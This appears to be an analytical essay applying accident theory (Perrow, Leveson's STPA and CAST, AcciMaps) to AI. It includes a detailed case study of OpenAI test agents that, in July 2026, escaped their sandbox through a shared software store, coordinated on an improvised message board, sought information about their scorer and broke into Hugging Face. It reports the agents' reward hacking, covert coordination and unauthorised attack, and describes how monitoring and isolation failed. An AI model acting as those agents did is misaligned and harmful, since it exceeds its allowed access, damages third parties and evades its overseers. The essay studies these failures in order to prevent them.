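Incompleteness makes AI a less typical case for Perrow than they suggest. His system accidents happen when small failures combine in ways nobody expected. If three models work in sequence, each is right 80 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chain succeeds in only

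0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

of cases. Its failures are frequent and unsurprising, and most of them need only one bad step.

One of their examples fits Leveson's model better. Children used Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, to order toys without their parents realising. Alexa processed the request correctly, the shop accepted the order and the payment went through. No part failed, but nothing in the system required an adult's consent.

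The suggested remedy is to loosen the coupling by adding a confirmation screen, for example when a language model passes commands to a self-driving car. That would work well for a change of destination but badly for emergency braking, and frequent requests for confirmation could encourage the same complacency as in Tempe.

### Looking for hazards in advance

Researchers have begun to apply STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident, to AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three products of different kinds:

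| Product | Type of AI | Who acts on the output | Main sources of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of blood infection in premature babies | A simple statistical model | A clinician decides | A meeting with developers and a published paper |
| Personalised insulin doses | A model that learns by trial and error | The device injects the dose | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months |
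| Pictures for planning videos | A generative model | An artist uses the picture | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

They concluded that the main steps of STPA work for AI but need more adapting for some kinds of model than for others. An analyst can inspect the statistical model much more easily than the picture generator. People also agree that an aircraft should not crash, but they disagree about what counts as harm from a generated picture. The researchers wrote a guideline, PHASE, to help other analysts deal with these differences.

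They report that STPA helped them trace harms to the people who could prevent them and detect problems that build up from several small issues. But they applied the method, adapted it and assessed its benefits themselves, so other teams would need to try the guideline before anyone could say how well it works, and none of the three products is a team of agents.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for research and wants to keep its confidential code from leaving the company. He started from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He listed six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, diagrammed the controllers and their commands, and considered how each command could be unsafe in each of Leveson's four ways. He then analyzed four unsafe actions in detail.

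One of the four was a late shutdown, in which the safety team notices a serious problem but leaves the agent running because the company wants to finish an important project. Mylius traced the delay to conflicting goals, a false belief that extra monitoring would be enough, and security staff without the authority to overrule research managers. An engineer who tested only the shutdown command would have missed these causes, because the command worked. The example also partly addresses the concern that analysts using STAMP will mistake a conflict over money for a misunderstanding, since Mylius identifies both the conflicting goals and the false belief.

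This is good evidence that STPA can direct attention to organisational hazards, but weak evidence that it does so better than other methods. He compared it with a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. He recommends a trial on a real system. To show how much effort STPA takes, he cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, though it is easier to recognise an important defect after the incident.

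*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists questions about AI for each part of a control loop, including the controller's decisions, its process model, the sensors and any delays. It applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI can be both a controller and the thing under control. But the paper covers only a simple loop in a system already in operation. Interactions matter most in systems with several AI agents, with no single controller, or with AI that modifies itself, and the researchers say they have not fully addressed these.

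*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, does begin with many agents. It uses constructed scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system to identify risks such as herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once, and tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

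A simple case of herding needs no faulty agent. Suppose 10,000 homes have batteries, and an agent in each home starts charging at 2 kilowatts when electricity becomes cheap. When the price drops, demand jumps by

10,000 × 2 kilowatts = 20 megawatts.

The price rises, all the agents stop, and the price drops again. Each agent is saving its owner money, and no controller is responsible for the total. If each agent waited a random time before starting, the jump would become a gradual rise.

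Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as something nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. Anyone who knows the agents' rule, the number of homes and how the price responds can predict the swings, though not by looking at a single battery. The rule is harder to know with learned agents, so a developer would have to simulate many of them together. Scenarios can show that a risk is possible and suggest what to simulate, but they can't show how likely the risk is.

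### Passing the analysis

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP because a model can perform well while the system around it is unsafe. But they doubt whether STAMP will transfer easily to AI, partly because developers specify AI systems by example. They also ask whether translating social and ethical harms into engineering terms leaves out what matters to the people affected. For instance, an analyst who records "wrong refusals of benefit" as a loss may never ask whether people can appeal.

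They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to assume wrongly that a system is safe because it passed. An analysis covers only what is inside its boundary and depends on its assumptions, as Shell's safety studies at Moerdijk did.

Such assumptions can become outdated often in AI systems. A company that rents an AI model over the internet may receive an updated version, much as Shell received a changed catalyst. Without a full specification, the company has even less than Shell had to check the new version against. It could reduce the danger by listing the assumptions in its analysis and retesting them after every update.

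Despite Perrow's objection to extra safeguards, Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. They think removing the hazard is better still. For example, an agent that summarises invoices cannot make payments if it has no access to the bank account, so it doesn't need a second agent to check them.

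### Which agent made the mistake?

After a team of agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to improve. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model can identify this agent from the log, the record of what every agent did.

They define a *decisive error* by a form of the counterfactual test. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action and adjust the later steps. The mistake is decisive if

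Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the principal cause.

The researchers collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems that used tools such as web browsers to answer practical questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reproduce the labels.

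| How the model read the log | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guessing at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The percentages are averages across two kinds of system, each tested with and without the correct answer available to the model. The best result for steps was barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell almost to zero. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, models designed to reason at greater length, did not reliably do better. Newer models may do better, but higher accuracy would only mean closer agreement with the experts' labels.

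The methods were more useful for finding patterns across runs. In one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. A developer could reasonably start with that agent, even without trusting the diagnosis of any single run.

When a run contains two errors, the definition may not pick the one most worth fixing. Suppose a school asks a team of agents how many 50-seat coaches it needs for 180 pupils. The right answer is four. At step 3 the reading agent copies the number of pupils as 108, and at step 9 the checking agent skips its comparison with the original list. The team orders three coaches. Correcting either error would have produced the right answer, so both are decisive, and the rule selects the reading agent only because it acted first. But a working check would also catch other agents' copying mistakes, so the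 checking agent may be the better one to improve.

Now suppose there is no checker, and a calculating agent assumes at step 6 that each coach has 70 seats.

| Errors corrected | Pupils | Seats per coach | Coaches ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 70 | 2 |
| Only the reader's | 180 | 70 | 3 |
| Only the calculator's | 108 | 50 | 3 |
| Both | 180 | 50 | 4 |

Each error is enough to make the answer wrong, so correcting only one of them doesn't fix it. Under the rule, no error counts as decisive, even though the run failed. Amina's forklift alarm raised the same problem, since the flat battery and the cut wire were each enough to silence it.

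Zhang and colleagues might avoid this result, because they say the steps after a correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing the calculator's separate mistake, correcting the reader produces four coaches, and the reader's mistake counts as decisive. But then a harmless mistake can also count as decisive. If an agent misspelled the school's name at step 1, correcting the misspelling and every later error would turn failure into success, so the misspelling would be decisive. The definition needs to state which later errors the analyst may repair.

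Unlike the investigators of Three Mile Island, a software developer can often rerun the system from a saved step. The developer of the coach-booking team could correct the reader, the calculator or both, and run each version many times, since agents do not always respond in the same way. If the original version succeeded in 5 of 50 runs and the version with a corrected reader in 30 of 50, the reader's error would be a contributing factor in the sense of Annex 13, even though correcting it did not guarantee success. The developer could report the number of successful runs after correcting each error and each combination of errors, without choosing a principal cause. Such tests are much harder after agents have acted on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the developer cannot restore those computers to an earlier state.

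## What caused the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026?

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of its systems and copied private data and code. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack and had meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI later attributed their behaviour to an unlikely combination of events, while others blamed the agents' training, OpenAI's security or the nature of complex technology.

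### From a missing file to an intrusion

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to write an attack that uses it. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet and from other agents, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal store. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives these dates:

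- *8 to 13 May.* During training, OpenAI unintentionally gave some agents tasks that needed files they could not reach. One agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board.
- *26 May.* Agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
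- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- *4 to 6 July.* Heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. Responders discovered that agents had gained an administrator's control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and set up a new copy. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see that the agents were communicating in this way, or why it mattered.
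- *7 July.* OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Just after midnight, Universal Time, agents reached the internet again.
- *11 to 13 July.* Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- *16 to 20 July.* Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On the 19th another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on the 20th it realised that they had probably carried out the attack.

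METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the middle of this period. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, took part. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which did much to end the attack. The investigators could not find out why they stopped.

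### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that they seemed more interested in how the scorer, the program that would mark their answers, worked. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already worked out the expected answers, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the agents hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

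In Leveson's terms, the agents had a faulty process model. With a correct one, many could have submitted their answers and would have had much less reason to attack anyone. OpenAI's test results would then have been misleading, but the agents might have left Hugging Face alone. The two accounts also imply different remedies, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not stop an agent looking for information about the scorer.

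Both accounts may be true, but of different agents. METR inferred motives from the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked, in about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack used the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model's summaries were misleading.

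### Bad luck, bad training or bad security?

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. None of the three was rare. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was

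(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be persistent. And although the new store had started without any messages, agents set up two message boards in it on 8 July. According to METR, the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

Unusual behaviour was also likely because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If only one agent in 5,000 would think of leaving a note, 20,000 agents would produce about four notes, and one note is enough to start a message board.

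The three conditions were also not independent. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. The events of May were therefore both a missed warning and part of what the model learned. Like the safeguards that shared a float, the conditions had a common source, so it was less surprising than it looked that they occurred together.

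This points to a failure of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, but the model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one training task OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident. METR adds that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

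The scoring gave them no reason to admit defeat. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article, reports an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that admitted failure received the same mark as one that was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a fail 0. An agent with a chance p of getting away with cheating can expect p points, which beats honesty whenever p is above zero. If being caught cost 3 points, the expected score would be

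p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

and cheating would pay only if the agent had more than a 75 per cent chance of success. The runs in July were tests, though, so the agents had probably learned to cheat from rewards in earlier training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. This is a somewhat fair criticism of the phrase "rare and unexpected", but a less fair one of the rest of the report, which devotes a long section to what the models learned in training.

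California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's security and management. He sued the company in November, and his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, says the state's complaint is about poor security practices.

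There is good evidence for this explanation too. One store served agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, many of the agents used the same login, and agents had already got out through the store in May. OpenAI stresses that several of the faults the agents exploited had been unknown. Engineers cannot repair unknown faults, but they can assume that some exist and put more than one independent barrier between an agent and the internet, as OpenAI now plans to do.

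OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the claims and that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Losing control of an agent is not the same as an attack, and some of these cases may have been trivial, but the number makes it harder to call such losses of control rare.

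These explanations are compatible. The intrusion would probably not have happened if the tasks had been solvable, the agents had respected their limits, or the sandbox had contained them. But the remedies differ in how many future accidents they would prevent. Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would help with only one test, and OpenAI says that it cannot easily ensure every training task is solvable. Better training and stronger barriers would also protect against agents that meet an impossible task elsewhere.

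In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave agents the instructions and software from its coding product for customers. This could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has published few details, but the results suggest that the more basic setup in the July tests made a large difference. According to METR, the July instructions did limit each agent to the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It is less clear why it did not add the wider instructions from its coding product, which encourage agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

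### Was it a normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, appeared nine days before the two detailed reports. It argues that such accidents are inevitable in complex technology, and that society should welcome the less damaging ones as a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks. It compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first national computer emergency response team.

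Perrow's stricter definition of a system accident requires failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards before the operators understand what is happening. The intrusion fits the interaction part of this definition well, because agents that were supposed to work alone made contact through a store for delivering software. METR found that together they achieved things none of them would probably have managed separately.

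Tight coupling describes only the last few days. Forty-six days passed between the internal team's observation on 26 May and the start of the intrusion, so OpenAI had time to take the store offline, rebuild it and consider whether to continue. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI. A system can therefore be loosely coupled while warnings accumulate and become tightly coupled when the accident starts, which a single position on Perrow's chart cannot show.

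The warnings are a bigger problem for the label. Perrow excluded accidents that resulted from large, avoidable mistakes, and OpenAI's responders had already identified the message board on 27 June and traced it to its source. Engineers had similarly identified the faulty relief valve before Three Mile Island. Perrow's defence was that warnings get lost among routine reports. That could apply here too, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts its staff receive.

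Staff had less reason to expect an attack on another company, which OpenAI calls the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the offensive without authorisation. But after May, the possibility that agents would escape was no longer a surprise. By Perrow's standard, the intrusion had some features of a system accident, but better management could probably have prevented it. The think tank's advice to build organisations that can respond to such incidents is sensible whether or not this one was preventable.

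### Where METR's inquiry could stop

Most investigators follow a stop rule without noticing, but an agreement set METR's. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They could ask what the agents did, how the agents reasoned and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

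The causes METR found lie within those limits: impossible tasks, large time budgets, a shared store and agents willing to help one another cheat. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents joined in because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, but the investigators could not pursue the idea. They also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. METR's report describes the agents in detail but contains very little about the people who left them running.

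METR acknowledges these limits, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, this did not affect anything important to its conclusions. The OpenAI report covers the earlier months and the company's response, but on both the company is describing its own conduct.

METR had asked for more in a proposal it published shortly before its inquiry began, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under the proposal, AI companies would keep a record of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review a deep investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and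 whether the agents had deceived anyone, and then look for the root cause.

"Root cause" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of safety work. The investigators would try to trace the behaviour to training, for example to particular reinforcement learning runs that had rewarded it, and ask whether the developer's planned changes would address that source. According to The Decoder, they would need access to the models themselves, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. Ideally they would also have ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

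An ablation is an unusually good counterfactual test because a developer can train a model with and without a certain kind of task, if it pays for the computing. OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI shows that cheating increased during training, as one would expect if rewards caused the cheating, but doesn't measure how much less the agents would have cheated without those rewards.

This use of the term could lead inquiries to stop at the training run, even though people selected the tasks, overlooked the broken ones and decided how closely to watch. An investigator who finds the reward that trained an agent to cheat still has to ask why nobody noticed it for months.

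### The factors at each level

An AcciMap can include such questions because it has rows above the agents and their equipment, but the evidence for those upper rows is thin. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. David Robinson, who had led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, argues in an essay that the company fixes problems only after they emerge (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Bonta likewise blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

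| Level | Factor | Evidence that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Government and regulators | European rules may not cover the main model | Weak: nobody has shown that a rule would have changed these tests |
| Company | A culture that reacts to problems instead of preventing them | Disputed: a former employee and the state allege it |
| Company | Unclear authority to stop a run when agents misbehave | Moderate: OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides |
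| Management of the tests | The restart on 7 July, with the same main model and many unsolvable tasks | Strong: without it, these agents could not have attacked |
| People's actions | The advice on 27 June to let the run continue | Uncertain: stopping that run might not have prevented the restart |
| Agents' actions | They shared what they found and joined the attack | Strong: transcripts and messages record it |
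| Equipment and surroundings | A shared store, and at Hugging Face, weaknesses in its systems and login details that users had left exposed online | Strong: the agents relied on all of them |

The last row includes conditions outside OpenAI. Hugging Face and its users could have made the intrusion harder, though that does not make them responsible for it. An analyst who drew only OpenAI's part of the map would miss these weaknesses, which other attackers could also use.

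### Two decisions to keep going

In CAST, Leveson's method for analysing accidents, the investigator must ask why each controller's action made sense at the time. The two most important decisions to explain this way are the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. The explanations in the fourth row below are inferences, because OpenAI has not published the reasoning of the people involved.

| Question | On-call responders, 27 June | Managers of the evaluation, 7 July |
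|---|---|---|
| What did they do? | Advised that the run could continue | Resumed the tests |
| What did they know? | Agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network | Agents had taken control of the old store, and engineers had closed the known routes |
| What may they have missed? | Agents had gained an administrator's control the day before | The message board showed that agents were working together |
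| Why might it have made sense? | Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the alert could look like normal activity | The known faults were repaired, and the new store was working |
| What is still unknown? | Whether they had heard about the observation of 26 May, and whether they had the authority to stop the run | Who approved the restart, what the responders had told them, and whether they were under pressure to finish |

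OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It also says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. That could explain why responders who understood the message board did not report its significance. Rasmussen described the same problem, in which people at one level cannot control what the level below does not report to them.

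The restart was the more important of the two decisions. If OpenAI had kept the tests off, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running. The effect of stopping the run on 27 June is harder to judge. A week later OpenAI interrupted its tests, investigated, and resumed within two days. A stop in June could easily have ended the same way, unless it had given someone time to ask why isolated agents were writing to each other. The managers repaired the store, which fits Hollnagel's "what you find is what you fix", and then ran a model with the same tendencies on many of the same impossible tasks.

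For the same reason, more alerts will not be enough. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. But an alert had already reached people on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. A new rule is more promising. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call responders would have had to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it.

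Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule would have worked in June, because that depends on how serious the alert would have seemed. Mowshowitz notes that the OpenAI report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the lawsuit, says that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. An investigator could use the rest to count how often staff had let a run continue after a similar warning without harm. If they had done so dozens of times, the advice of 27 June was normal practice at OpenAI, and replacing the people on call would change very little.

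## Does systemic explanation weaken accountability?

Even if the advice of 27 June was normal practice at OpenAI, somebody allowed that practice to develop, and a systemic explanation could let that person escape notice. Critics of such explanations worry that when investigators list enough contributing factors, nobody seems to have decided anything. They also worry that an organisation can blame complexity for the results of its own choices, which is roughly what OpenAI's critics thought it did when it cited a rare combination of events.

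### Four kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, which the legal scholar H. L. A. Hart helped to separate. Suppose a hotel guest scalds her hand under a bathroom tap. A plumber had set the boiler too high, and the manager, who was supposed to test the water every month, had not done so.

- *Causal contribution.* The plumber helped to cause the injury, whether or not he did anything wrong. Perhaps he followed a misprinted manual.
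- *Role responsibility.* Testing the water was the manager's job.
- *Blame.* Whether the manager deserves criticism depends on what he knew and what he could have done. He would deserve less if the owner had given him three hotels to run at once.
- *Legal liability.* The hotel company may have to compensate the guest, even if nobody who works there deserves blame.

The counterfactual test only helps establish whether something contributed to an accident. Blame also depends on whose job it was to prevent it and what they knew, so showing that an accident had many causes is not enough to show that nobody is to blame.

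### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

All five members of a board might vote to open a footbridge despite an engineer's warning. If the rules require a unanimous vote, each member could have stopped the opening. If a majority is enough, the bridge would have opened without any one member's vote. Each member can then truthfully say that their own vote made no difference, although together they plainly made the decision. The same puzzle arises with Amina's forklift alarm, which had both a flat battery and a cut wire.

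Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person contributed and whether they have a good excuse, such as ignorance they could not have avoided. He rejected the two easiest answers, holding only the person at the top responsible or holding the group responsible as a whole. He also did not accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. On this view, all five board members have to answer for the bridge, but one who never received the engineer's warning has a better defence than one who read it.

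### Was the Challenger launch a mistake?

The best-known systemic account of a disaster is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's years-long study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals in the joints. Their managers overruled them. Challenger lifted off at 36°F, and all seven people aboard died.

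Vaughan was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, expected to find "amoral, calculating managers". The documents convinced her that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, made a repair and watched the next shuttle return safely. After this happened repeatedly, NASA came to accept damage to the seals as a normal risk. Vaughan named this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from a safety standard as acceptable because nothing terrible has followed.

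Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake, and that organisations systematically produce such mistakes. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, found this conclusion offensive. He thought the word "mistake" made the decision to launch sound like pressing the wrong button, and hid the accountability of the people who made it. Much of his evidence came from Vaughan's own book. Senior NASA officials had deliberately weakened the agency's internal safety system and cut spending on tests. Allinson adds that NASA had chosen Thiokol's joint although its engineering ranked last among four competing designs. The night before the launch, middle managers did not tell their superiors how strongly the engineers objected, and nobody told the crew.

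Vaughan pointed out that NASA's rules did not oblige the middle managers to report the argument. Allinson replied that a rule is a poor excuse when lives are at stake. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

Vaughan's evidence is good on whether the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but it doesn't settle whether they were careless. A driver who sincerely believes the road is clear, but has not looked, is still at fault. According to Allinson, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, estimated about 1 in 100 from past performance. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without a disaster. If Feynman was right, the chance of such a record was

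0.99^24 ≈ 79 per cent,

so those 24 flights were almost no evidence for the managers' figure. Feynman also objected to treating partial damage to a seal as a safety margin. If a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, he argued, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA's engineers and managers could have reasoned this way before the launch.

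Allinson is less fair when he suggests that Vaughan leaves out powerful people. He quotes her writing that "powerful elites" took actions that compromised the shuttle's design. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if the launch decision was a mistake that followed the rules, and the earlier budget cuts were deliberate choices that made such a mistake more likely. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan wants regulators to pay more attention to the social setting of decisions. That is useful advice for preventing disasters, but a reader who remembers only the phrase "normalization of deviance" may forget that somebody created the setting at NASA and not ask who did.

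### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with aluminium panels with a highly combustible plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in September 2024, and its findings are a good test of the usual replies to critics who say that systemic explanation weakens accountability.

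Defenders of systemic analysis often reply that explaining a decision does not excuse it. The Grenfell inquiry, for example, explained why so many professionals accepted the cladding panels. Other buildings already had them without apparent trouble, and government guidance did not make clear that a panel could meet its standard for surfaces and still be unsuitable. The inquiry nevertheless found that the architects, Studio E, had failed to recognise the danger "as a reasonably competent architect should have done".

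An explanation can still change how much blame people deserve. The inquiry found that manufacturers had deliberately manipulated tests and tried to mislead buyers. A buyer who relies on a manipulated test result deserves less criticism than one who knows the true result, and the manufacturer deserves more.

Another reply is that systemic analysis moves attention from operators to executives and regulators, as happened in the Grenfell Tower inquiry. In its first report, in 2019, the inquiry covered the night of the fire and criticised how control room staff handled calls and how some fire commanders acted. In its second report, it attributed the London Fire Brigade's weaknesses in training and organisation mainly to a chronic lack of effective leadership. It also traced warnings about the cladding panels back to 1991 and criticised the government for failing to act on them.

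Investigators who talk about the whole organisation do not always focus on the people at the top. Silbey (2009) observed that since the 1990s a damaged "safety culture" has become a familiar explanation for failures. According to a summary of her argument in The Field Guide's *Taming Prometheus*, mainstream writers on safety culture tend to place responsibility on the lowest-status workers and ignore differences in power. The phrase can also obscure decisions made by senior managers. For example, saying that Uber had an inadequate safety culture describes a condition that nobody chose. If a report says instead that Uber removed the second operator from its test cars, an investigator can ask who made that decision.

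The Grenfell panel asked who had chosen the panels. Nobody accepted having done so, and everyone questioned said that someone else had been responsible for checking that they were suitable. This looks like an excuse after the event, but the confusion was also one of the causes of the fire. Suppose three firms could each notice a dangerous panel. A firm that knows the check is its own job misses the danger 20 per cent of the time, and a firm that assumes somebody else is checking misses it 80 per cent of the time. If the firms work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

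0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent

when each accepts the job, but

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

when each leaves it to the others. Clear role responsibility is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to find out afterwards who should answer for a failure.

Arconic, which made the panels, defended itself more carefully, saying that a panel supplier cannot "by itself" assess whether a whole cladding system complies with the rules. Lawyers for bereaved families, survivors and residents quoted this passage to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. The company's claim is partly true, because a wall's safety also depends on its insulation and how builders put it together. But a manufacturer can know how its own panel burns, and can tell its customers. Investigators can often answer such appeals to complexity by separating what an organisation could not have known about the whole system from what it knew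 about its own part.

### What a systemic report leaves undecided

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry panel said that everyone it criticised had contributed to the disaster, but not to the same degree. It also made findings about particular companies and people, including that Harley Facades, the cladding subcontractor, "bears a significant degree of responsibility", according to Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players*. It criticised Robert Black, chief executive of the organisation that managed the tower, for not keeping his board and the local council properly informed about fire safety.

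| Kind of responsibility | What a systemic report usually settles | What the Grenfell panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Most of it, though with less certainty at higher levels | The fire engineers, Exova, never finished their safety strategy; if they had considered the cladding, they would probably have found the problem |
| Role responsibility | Part of it, if the investigators study contracts and duties | Harley, as a specialist, should have known the properties of the materials; nobody understood who had to approve the panels |
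| Blame | Very little, unless they also establish what people knew | Mostly incompetence, with some dishonesty and greed |
| Legal liability | Nothing | Nothing: a British public inquiry has no power to rule on civil or criminal liability |

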